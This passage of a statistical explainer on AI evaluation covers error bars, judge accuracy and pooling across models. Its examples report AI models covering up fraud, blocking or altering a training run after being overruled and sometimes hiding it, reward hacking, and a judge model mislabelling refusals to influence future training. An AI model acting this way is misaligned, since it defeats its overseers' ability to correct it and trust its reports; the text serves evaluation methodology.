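The standard error is the square root of that, 9.8 percentage points. An evaluator who treats the trials as 100 independent observations would calculate √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 points. Even a million runs per scenario would only reduce the correct standard error to 8.9 points. For the average rate in the five tested scenarios, however, only the within-scenario term counts, and the standard error is about 4.1 points. The simple calculation therefore slightly overstates the standard error for the fixed-scenario rate and greatly understates it for the generalised rate.

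Milletarì and Kundu simulated a larger case, with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. They drew each task's success rate at random between 0% and 100%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, while pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5.

The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, but Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures. More runs, or more scenarios found the same way, would not correct for this selection.

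### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation measures how alike two runs of the same scenario are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = τ²/(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]) = τ²/(μ(1 − μ))

If every scenario has the same failure rate, the ICC is 0. If the model always fails in some scenarios and never in the others, it is 1, and a single run reveals everything about a scenario. Putting the ICC into the variance formula gives

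Var(p̄) = [μ(1 − μ)/(*MN*)] · [1 + (*N* − 1) · ICC]

The left bracket is the variance for *MN* independent trials. The right bracket is the design effect, which survey researchers have long used when they interview several people in the same village. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

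In the example, the ICC is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.19 = 4.6, so the 100 trials give about as much information as 22 trials that each use a new scenario. The table shows how much the result depends on the ICC when the generalised rate is 30%.

| ICC | Design effect, 20 runs per scenario | Effective sample size of 100 trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
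| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51 | 6.4 points |
| 0.19 | 4.6 | 22 | 9.8 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 14.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20.5 points |

Even an ICC of 0.05 halves the effective sample size, because the design effect multiplies it by 19.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 15 tasks, with five attempts at each. It reports that intervals that treat attempts as independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that account for grouping by task. For one model that passed 60 of 75 attempts, the Wilson interval is 70% to 87%, and the interval that accounts for grouping is 63% to 93%. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a design effect of 2.25, so 75 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the intraclass correlation (ICC)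 is roughly 0.3.

The same arithmetic applies when scenarios are variants of one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an ICC of about 0.74 between school maths problems written from the same template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Real software bugs, grouped by software project, had a median ICC of only 0.03. An evaluator who asks an AI to write ten variations on one cover-up story can't know in advance whether results on them will be strongly correlated, as with the maths problems, or only weakly, as with the bugs.

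Qiu also checked whether the design effect can predict the loss of precision before an evaluation begins. With an ICC from a separate pilot, the formula predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured ratio was 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the comparison sample contained a large share of all templates, which made repeated samples more alike than the formula assumes. Correcting the formula for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

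### Standard errors with few scenarios

An evaluator doesn't need to know the ICC in advance, because the data contain an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for grouped data:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_{i,c} − s̄)(*s*_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the total number of trials, *s*_{i,c} is 1 if trial *i* in group *c* failed and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall share of failures. The sum is over all pairs of trials in the same group. If trials in a group tend to have the same outcome, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When every group has the same number of trials, the formula is almost exactly √(Σ(*p*_c − p̄)²)/*M*, so only the groups' failure rates matter.

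The fraud cover-up data has only one scenario, but its 13 models can serve as groups for an illustration. The models failed in 119 of 260 trials, or 46%. If we treat that as an estimate for similar models in general, the ordinary standard error is 3.1 points, and clustering by model raises it to 10.2. The 260 trials are therefore about as informative as 24 independent ones.

Miller found a similar ratio on DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the clustered error was 10% larger than the ordinary one.

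Those tests have hundreds of groups, but clustered standard errors are unreliable with only five scenarios. In the example above, where half of all scenarios have a 10% failure rate and half have 50%, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five scenarios come from the same half. Their failure rates then look alike, so the clustered standard error is small and the interval sits around 10% or 50%, missing the true rate of 30%. That chance alone is higher than the 5% chance of error that a 95% interval allows. The formula also measures differences from the sample's own average, so with five groups of equal size, its estimate of the variance is about 20% too low on average. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard error is known precisely. With five groups, the standard correction raises the multiplier to 2.78.

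Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data in which each group had its own success rate. In small data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals contained the true average as often as they should. Only a Bayesian method based on the beta-binomial distribution, a simple multilevel model, had correct coverage across sample sizes. It assumes that the groups' rates follow a beta distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread from the data. As in their simpler tests, the comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data matched its priors.

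The cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups instead of single trials, fails in much the same way. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. For the software bugs, coverage was 53% with two projects and zero with one. With only one group, every redraw contains that same group, so the interval can't reflect how much results might differ between groups.

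Evaluators with few scenarios therefore need information from elsewhere. Qiu took the ICC from a pilot or from earlier systems' results and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, this restored coverage to 93–98%. But the ICC depends on the model as well as the tasks. For the software bugs, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the tested systems. A value from older models with many failures could be badly wrong for a new model that rarely fails.

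### How much runs of the same task vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary from run to run. They tested three coding models on 500 software bugs, using two agent programs and two settings for how randomly the models choose words. They ran the full test ten times for each of the 12 combinations, which produced 60,000 transcripts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who ran the test only once could have reported any of those ten scores.

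These gaps are roughly what chance would produce. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, and the standard deviations here were at most 1.8 points. These standard deviations are smaller than the binomial formula suggests. One model averaged 23.9%, and 500 independent trials at that rate would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but the measured figure was 1.4. It was lower because all ten repetitions used the same 500 bugs, so only the within-task term contributed. Comparing the two variances suggests an ICC of about 0.5 for this model. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for another, although ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Repeating a fixed test therefore captures only part of the variance that matters for new tasks of the same kind, roughly half for the first model and less than half for the second.

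Even with the random choice of words turned off, the scores still varied between runs, with a standard deviation as high as 1.8 points, because the software that serves a model introduces small rounding differences, for instance when it processes several users' requests together. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that the small differences grew into different strategies.

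Early divergence helps an evaluator who wants independent runs, but it doesn't always happen. When García-Carrasco and colleagues turned off random word choice in preliminary tests on their own hardware, repeated attempts were nearly identical. An evaluator would learn little from twenty such attempts about how a model behaves at its normal settings.

Different conversations can still have correlated outcomes if they share something that changes between batches of runs. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time when the auditor is pushy and 20% of the time when it is mild, and the auditor is equally likely to be either. If the auditor chooses its manner independently in every trial, the binomial model holds with a failure probability of 50%, and the number of failures in 20 trials has a standard deviation of 2.2. If the auditor keeps one manner for the whole batch, the count will usually be near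 4 or near 16, and its standard deviation is 6.3. This extra variation is called overdispersion, and it cannot be detected from a single batch.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion in a set of competition maths problems and in Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. In their initial model, an agent's ability and a task's difficulty determine its chance of success. The model fit both tests markedly better when they replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which allows extra variation. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI tools find known security flaws in code, also reports that repeated passes are more correlated than the binomial model allows.

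Both results could occur even if repeated runs don't influence each other. An agent may be better at a particular task than its general ability would predict, and that advantage would recur in every attempt. This would not invalidate a binomial interval for one model in one fixed scenario, but it does matter when generalising from a few scenarios to many.

### Changes in the served model

Most evaluators access commercial models over the internet, so a provider can change the model, its default settings or its safety filters between trials. All trials before such a change test the same version of the system. An evaluator who finishes 20 runs in an afternoon has only one observation of anything that varies from week to week. Running every model's trials over the same period at least keeps such a change from affecting only some models' results.

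In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran into problems of this kind with Petri. In audits about harmful requests, the provider's filter blocked one of their two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol, under two of the three conditions they wanted to compare, so they had to leave it out of the analysis. In another trial, the other auditor wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place. The trial still received the lowest possible score for bad behaviour, and a simple count would have included it as a clean run.

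### How much depends on the auditor

If all trials use the same auditor, its habits affect every one of them. Slater and colleagues tested two coding agents with two auditors, running each pair 20 times. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, in this case using an illegitimate workaround for an impossible coding task. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two agents averaged 4.8 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored near the bottom. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that the behaviour was rare.

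The auditor's instructions also affected the scores. When the team gave the Grok auditor a real software project as inspiration, the scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Giving the auditors records of how the tested agent had behaved on a related test raised the scores for all four pairs. A short summary of that test, without the records, produced most of the increase.

Studies of customer-service agents find smaller effects. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven different models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. With one run per task, chance alone would typically produce a range of about six points among seven equally good simulated users, so the choice of simulated user probably does affect the score. But without one weak simulated user, the range halves to 7.6 points, which is not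 far from what chance could produce.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) averaged three runs for each simulated user on 115 retail tasks and found a gap of nearly nine points between two of the users. The gap is about three standard errors, but it is somewhat less convincing because it is the largest of the six comparisons among four users.

*TurnFlow* (2026) is a counterexample, because replacing the model behind its simulated user changed the pass rates of four tested models by at most four points over 100 scenarios, and the same model ranked first each time. The language model interprets replies and writes the simulated user's messages, but a fixed rule decides what the user does next, which probably limits the effect of replacing the model. A Petri auditor has far more freedom because it also invents the files and tool results.

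Simulated users are also more uniform and more cooperative than people, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulated users with 451 human participants on the same 165 tasks. Twenty conversations with one simulated user therefore probably vary less than conversations with twenty people.

Differences between auditors also add to the variance. If each auditor shifts the failure rate by its own fixed amount in every scenario, and these shifts have variance ω², then using *A* auditors adds ω²/*A*. The standard deviation across the seven simulated users in Jain and Sandhu's study was about 5 points. With a standard deviation of that size and a single auditor, the standard error in the five-scenario example rises from 9.8 to 11.0 points. If the evaluator wants a result that holds for auditors in general, the standard error would still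 be at least 5 points with 1,000 scenarios.

The remedy is to run the same scenarios with more than one auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each of 181 scenarios once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, and three judges scored every transcript. Each tested model therefore received 1,086 scores, but they came from only 362 conversations, 181 scenarios and two auditors. Two auditors are enough to show that results depend on the auditor, but far too few to estimate how much auditors differ in general.

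## How do the judge's mistakes change a measured rate?

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. GPT-5.5 judged the trials in the fraud cover-up data, and Lynch and colleagues note that their error bars don't account for its mistakes. A judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless trial, and running more trials doesn't correct either kind of mistake.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the measured rate

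A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a trial that ended in failure. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it clears a trial that didn't, so a specificity of 98% means a false-alarm rate of 2%. A trial counts as a failure here if a careful human reader would call it one under the same definition of failure.

If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share Se of the failures and a share 1 − Sp of the other trials. The expected measured rate is the sum of the two:

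measured rate = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp)

The table applies this to a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged trials that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 90% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 97% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

When the true failure rate is near zero, false alarms outnumber missed failures because almost every trial is a success that the judge could mark as a failure. A model that never fails would still have a measured rate of 2% on average, and this judge would record at least one failure in 20 runs 33% of the time. If GPT-5.5 is about as accurate as this judge, the single failure recorded for Claude Opus 4.8 could easily be a false alarm. When the true rate is high, the measured rate is too low because there are many failures to miss. For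 this judge, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true rate of 16.7%.

Social media companies have the same problem when they estimate how often users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with a language model as the judge. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, while a sensitivity of 90% lowers it by at most a tenth. The Pinterest team therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

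### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

With the same judge and a measured rate of 3%, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 1.1%. Roughly two thirds of the flagged trials were false alarms. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

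The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failures and harmless trials at the same rate. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction works badly for poor judges.

The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flags none of a model's 20 runs, the formula gives −0.02/0.88, or −2.3%. This happens when the judge raises fewer false alarms than expected, either by chance or because its specificity on these transcripts is higher than the assumed 98%. Analysts usually report zero instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of review items as similar or not, did this whenever the measured share fell below the judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Replacing negative values with zero is reasonable for one model but biases an average over many. For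 models that never fail, estimates from 20 runs would average 1.5% after this replacement, so an analyst should average the corrected rates with their negative values left in.

No formula can correct the measured rate if the judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. This was partly because the program that issued the final verdict never used the judge's notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the program failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule.

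### Uncertainty about the judge

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have checked by hand, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry this uncertainty into the corrected rate. If people have checked *m*₁ real failures and *m*₀ harmless trials, the variance of the corrected rate θ̂ is approximately

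Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + (1 − θ̂)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ̂² · Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁]/*J*²

Here p̂ is the measured rate in *n* trials. The first term covers the randomness of the trials, and the other two cover the uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity.

Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 independent trials. In a separate hand-checked set, it cleared 49 of 50 harmless transcripts and caught 9 of 10 failures. The corrected rate is again 1.1%. If we treated the judge's error rates as known exactly, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points and a Wilson-based interval would run from 0.1% to 2.6%. Including the uncertainty in those rates raises the standard error to 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which also adjusts for small samples, then runs from 0% to 5.3%.

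About 93% of the variance in this example comes from specificity, so further checking should go mostly to harmless transcripts, and it may need many of them. If people check 50 harmless transcripts and find no false alarms, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still 5.8%. As with failures, bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 transcripts with none.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 hand-checked ones. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

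They also compared using people's limited reading time to calibrate a judge with using it to estimate the rate directly. For rare failures, calibration is worthwhile only if the judge is extremely accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be at least about 96% when the true failure rate is 5%, and about 99% when it is 1%. Below those levels, people get a more precise estimate by checking the same number of randomly chosen trials and using the failure rate they find, even if the judge can score unlimited trials for free.

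### Combining human and automated verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge to improve them. People check a random sample of the trials, and the judge scores all of them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ · (judge's rate in all trials − judge's rate in sample)

If the judge flags 5% of all trials but only 3% of the sample, the sample probably contains too few failures, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the rate from the human verdicts almost unchanged.

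Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built software for this and tested it in simulations. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation depends on the failure rate as well as the judge. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it is about 0.80 when the model fails 30% of the time but 0.30 when the model fails 1.1% of the time.

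Arawjo also warns against the common practice of reporting high agreement between a judge and people and then analysing the judge's scores as if they were correct. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. The software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items, so it can't correct a single model's 20 runs.

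The Rogan–Gladen correction can use transcripts from an earlier study with a different failure rate, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates in both studies. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the trials under study, but it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same as in other studies.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges based on the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

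### Errors that differ between models

If a judge has the same error rates for every model, the expected difference between two measured rates is *J* times the true difference, so the judge's mistakes shrink the difference but don't reverse it. If the error rates differ between models, the mistakes can reverse it. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time and model B 8%, and the judge raises no false alarms but catches 60% of A's failures and 95% of B's. The expected measured rates are 6% for A and 7.6% for B, so the worse model looks safer, and running more trials would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

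Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge's mistakes reversed the order of two models. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of a set of biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B did, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

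This was an extreme case with a very poor judge. But even on maths questions, where the judge did better and the two models were almost tied, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both showed a difference that wasn't there. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty.

Judges may make unequal errors because they favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written the answer. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. In the fraud cover-up data, GPT-5.5 judged its own 20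 runs, so its 13 recorded failures may be an undercount.

The UK AI Security Institute has a framework for finding such patterns while evaluating the models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe each score with a regression. For a yes-or-no verdict, it can take this form:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + judge effect + model effect + judge-by-model effect

The judge effect measures how strict a judge is with every model. The judge-by-model effect measures extra strictness or leniency towards one model, so it can reveal self-preference. A larger version puts human and automated judges in two groups, and its estimates for judges with few verdicts also use data from the rest of their group. The method is Bayesian and gives a credible interval for every effect.

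The regression can also separate random disagreement from consistent differences in strictness, which a single agreement score combines. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. The analysis also needs some human verdicts, because comparing automated judges with one another won't reveal a mistake they all make.

### When the verdict depends on how people will use it

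A judge's error rates can change even when the transcripts stay the same. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten were about experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight were about surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the researchers treated "non-compliant" as the correct label for all 18.

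The researchers varied what they told the judge about how its label would be used, and made 90 calls per judge and condition. When they stated no consequence, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 18.9% of calls. This rose to 74.4% when they said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models out of the behaviour they showed, and fell to 3.3% when they said this about transcripts labelled compliant. Some of Opus 4.8's written reasoning included the objection that an accurate label would train models not to refuse harmful requests.

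The 90 calls reuse 18 transcripts, so they are not independent. The change is still far too large to be due to chance, because every condition used the same transcripts. A few of the correct labels are debatable, but that can't explain why Opus 4.8 changed its answers when only the stated use changed.

Comparisons between judges are much less reliable. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls in the first condition and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. But the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, and hadn't searched as thoroughly for issues that might sway other companies' models. Low error rates on these transcripts don't show those models would be reliable on other subjects.

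Anyone correcting a measured rate should calibrate the judge with the same instructions and the same kind of transcripts as in the evaluation. Opus 4.8's sensitivity to non-compliance was at most 26% in the first condition and may have been as high as 97% in the second. A clearer definition also helped. When the instructions said that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliant, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls in the first condition.

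### Reading transcripts by hand

In a small study, the simplest remedy is to read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the cleared ones. Reading the flagged transcripts removes the false alarms, which are the main problem at low failure rates. The sample of cleared transcripts lets readers estimate how many failures the judge missed. If they check one cleared transcript in five, each missed failure they find counts as about five.

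*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used this design to look for faulty reference answers in a test of database queries. Experts read all 73 flagged questions and found that only 40 had faulty answers. They also read 40 questions from each of two unflagged groups. The interval for the estimated share of faulty answers in the whole test was 12.2% to 22.8%. Three quarters of the estimate's variance came from the larger unflagged group, in which the automated check had never rejected an answer.

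In the fraud cover-up data, GPT-5.5 flagged 119 trials and cleared 141. Suppose readers check 40 of the cleared trials at random and find no missed failures. The 141 could still include as many as eight, because a random sample of 40 would miss all eight about 6% of the time. Eight missed failures would hardly matter if they were spread over the 13 models, but if they all belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate would rise from 0% to 40%. So it is worth reading all 20 transcripts for each model with few recorded failures.

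In larger studies, missed failures are hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 cleared transcripts from each benchmark. Its reviewers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and the intervals for sensitivity remained wide.

Human readers make mistakes too. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, the two experts, who did not see the automated verdicts, disagreed about whether an answer was faulty in about 6% of cases. When the failure rate is 1% or 2%, that much disagreement could matter more than the number of trials. Reading also can't make up for a small number of runs, because 20 runs leave the rate uncertain even when every verdict is correct.

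## How can results for many models improve the estimate for each?

Evaluators usually test several models, and each model's results contain some information about the others. If every other model fails about half the time in a scenario, a model with no failures in 20 runs has probably been a little lucky. Partial pooling accounts for this by estimating all the failure rates together and moving each estimate toward the group average, by an amount that depends on how similar the models are. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

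### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, describes three ways to analyse repeated yes-or-no trials on a group of items. One, called no pooling, treats the items as unrelated, so each AI model's estimate depends only on its own runs. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for single models work this way.

Complete pooling assumes that all the models have the same failure rate. For the 13 models in the fraud cover-up data, it would estimate that rate at 46%, with an interval from 40% to 52%. The interval is narrow because the estimate uses all 260 runs. But two of the 13 models had no failures in 20 runs, and a model that fails 46% of the time has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of doing that.

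Partial pooling lies between these extremes. It estimates from the data how similar the models are. Each model's estimate moves almost all the way to the group average if the models' results differ no more than chance would explain, and hardly moves if they differ far more than that.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

Shrinkage began with a surprising theorem. Suppose a researcher measures several quantities once each, and every measurement has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more quantities, another method has a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

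In 1961, James and Stein published a simple formula for such a method. The researcher picks any guess *c* in advance and moves every measurement toward it:

estimate of quantity *i* = *c* + (1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*) · (*X*ᵢ − *c*), where *S* = Σ(*X*ᵢ − *c*)²

The formula works because errors spread the measurements out, so they tend to lie farther from *c* than the true values do. On average, *S* exceeds the same sum for the true values by *k*. If *S* is large, most of the distance reflects the true values, and the formula changes the measurements little. If all the true values equal *c*, the formula's estimates have an expected total squared error of 2, compared with *k* for the raw measurements.

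Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. To do this, they shrank each early average toward the group's average instead of a fixed guess, keeping only about 21% of the player's distance from the group's average.

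Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that makes chance variation roughly equal for all players, and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18. Thurman Munson, for example, had a hit in 17.8% of his early attempts and 31.6% of his later ones, and shrinkage raised his prediction to 24.4%. Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He had a hit in 40.0% of his early attempts and 34.6% of his later ones, and shrinkage lowered his prediction to 29.0%. Such exceptions can occur because the theorem covers the total error, not the error for each player.

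Such strong shrinkage made sense because the players were very similar in ability. Their early averages had a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points, only slightly more than the 6.6 points that chance alone would have produced among equally good players.

### The beta-binomial estimate

Failure counts from 20 runs don't follow a bell curve, especially near 0% and 100%, so it is better to pool them with a beta distribution. Assume that each model's failure rate *p* is a random draw from Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). As with the priors for a single model, *k* failures in *n* trials turn this into Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), because Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). The average of the new distribution is the pooled estimate:

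(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

The group therefore counts as *a* + *b* extra trials, *a* of them failures. The estimate is a weighted average of the model's own observed failure rate, with weight *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*), and the group average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), with weight (*a* + *b*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

With only one model, the analyst has to choose *a* and *b*. With a dozen, the counts themselves can supply them, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. The simplest fit uses the average μ of the models' observed shares and their variance *s*². If runs are independent, the intraclass correlation between runs of the same model is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), and the design-effect formula becomes

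*s*² = [μ(1 − μ)/*n*] · [1 + (*n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)]

In the fraud cover-up data, μ is 0.458 and *s*² is 0.146. The left bracket is 0.0124, which is the variance we would expect if all the models had the same failure rate. The observed variance is 11.8 times as large. So 19/(*a* + *b* + 1) must be 10.8, which makes *a* + *b* about 0.76, with *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.41.

In each model's estimate, the results for the whole group carry less weight than one extra trial. For a model with no failures in 20 runs, the estimate is 0.35/20.76, or 1.7%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 8 failures, stays at 40%.

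The estimate for a clean record is below the 2.4% from the Jeffreys prior, even though the group average is 46%, because of the shape of the fitted distribution. With *a* and *b* both below ½, the distribution puts even more weight near 0% and 100% than the Jeffreys prior does, which makes a rate very close to zero quite plausible. The upper end of the 95% credible interval also falls, from 11.7% to 9.8%.

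### A scenario in which the models are more alike

Lynch and colleagues also tested 12 of the 13 models in another scenario, where pooling has more effect. In it, a fictional AI company has decided to remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. The tested model works as the project's research agent and has objected, but its manager has overruled it. The judge recorded whether the model blocked or changed the training run without permission.

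Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid one of its 11 interventions. The other ten models always told the team when they intervened. The counts below include both hidden and disclosed interventions, and each is out of 20 runs.

| Model | Record tampering | Pooled estimate | Unauthorised intervention | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 98% | 8 | 40% |
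| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 93% | 3 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 84% | 5 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 84% | 11 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 64% | 7 | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 64% | not tested | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 40% | 13 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 31% | 19 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 16% | 2 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11% | 8 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 6.5% | 5 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.7% | 11 | 53% |
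| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 1.7% | 8 | 40% |

The models intervened in 100 of 240 runs, or 41.7%. The variance of their individual intervention rates is 0.055, about 4.5 times what chance would produce among identical models. The same calculation gives *a* + *b* of about 4.4. The estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 10% to 16%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls from 95% to 85%.

Lynch and colleagues call Grok 4.3's rate, 3 in 20, the lowest of all, but they also report a lower rate, 2 in 20, for Opus 4.7. If the correct count for Opus 4.7 were 4, *a* + *b* would be 5.1, and if the correct count for Grok 4.3 were 1, *a* + *b* would be 3.7. Neither correction would change the general conclusion.

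### Why the data set the strength of pooling

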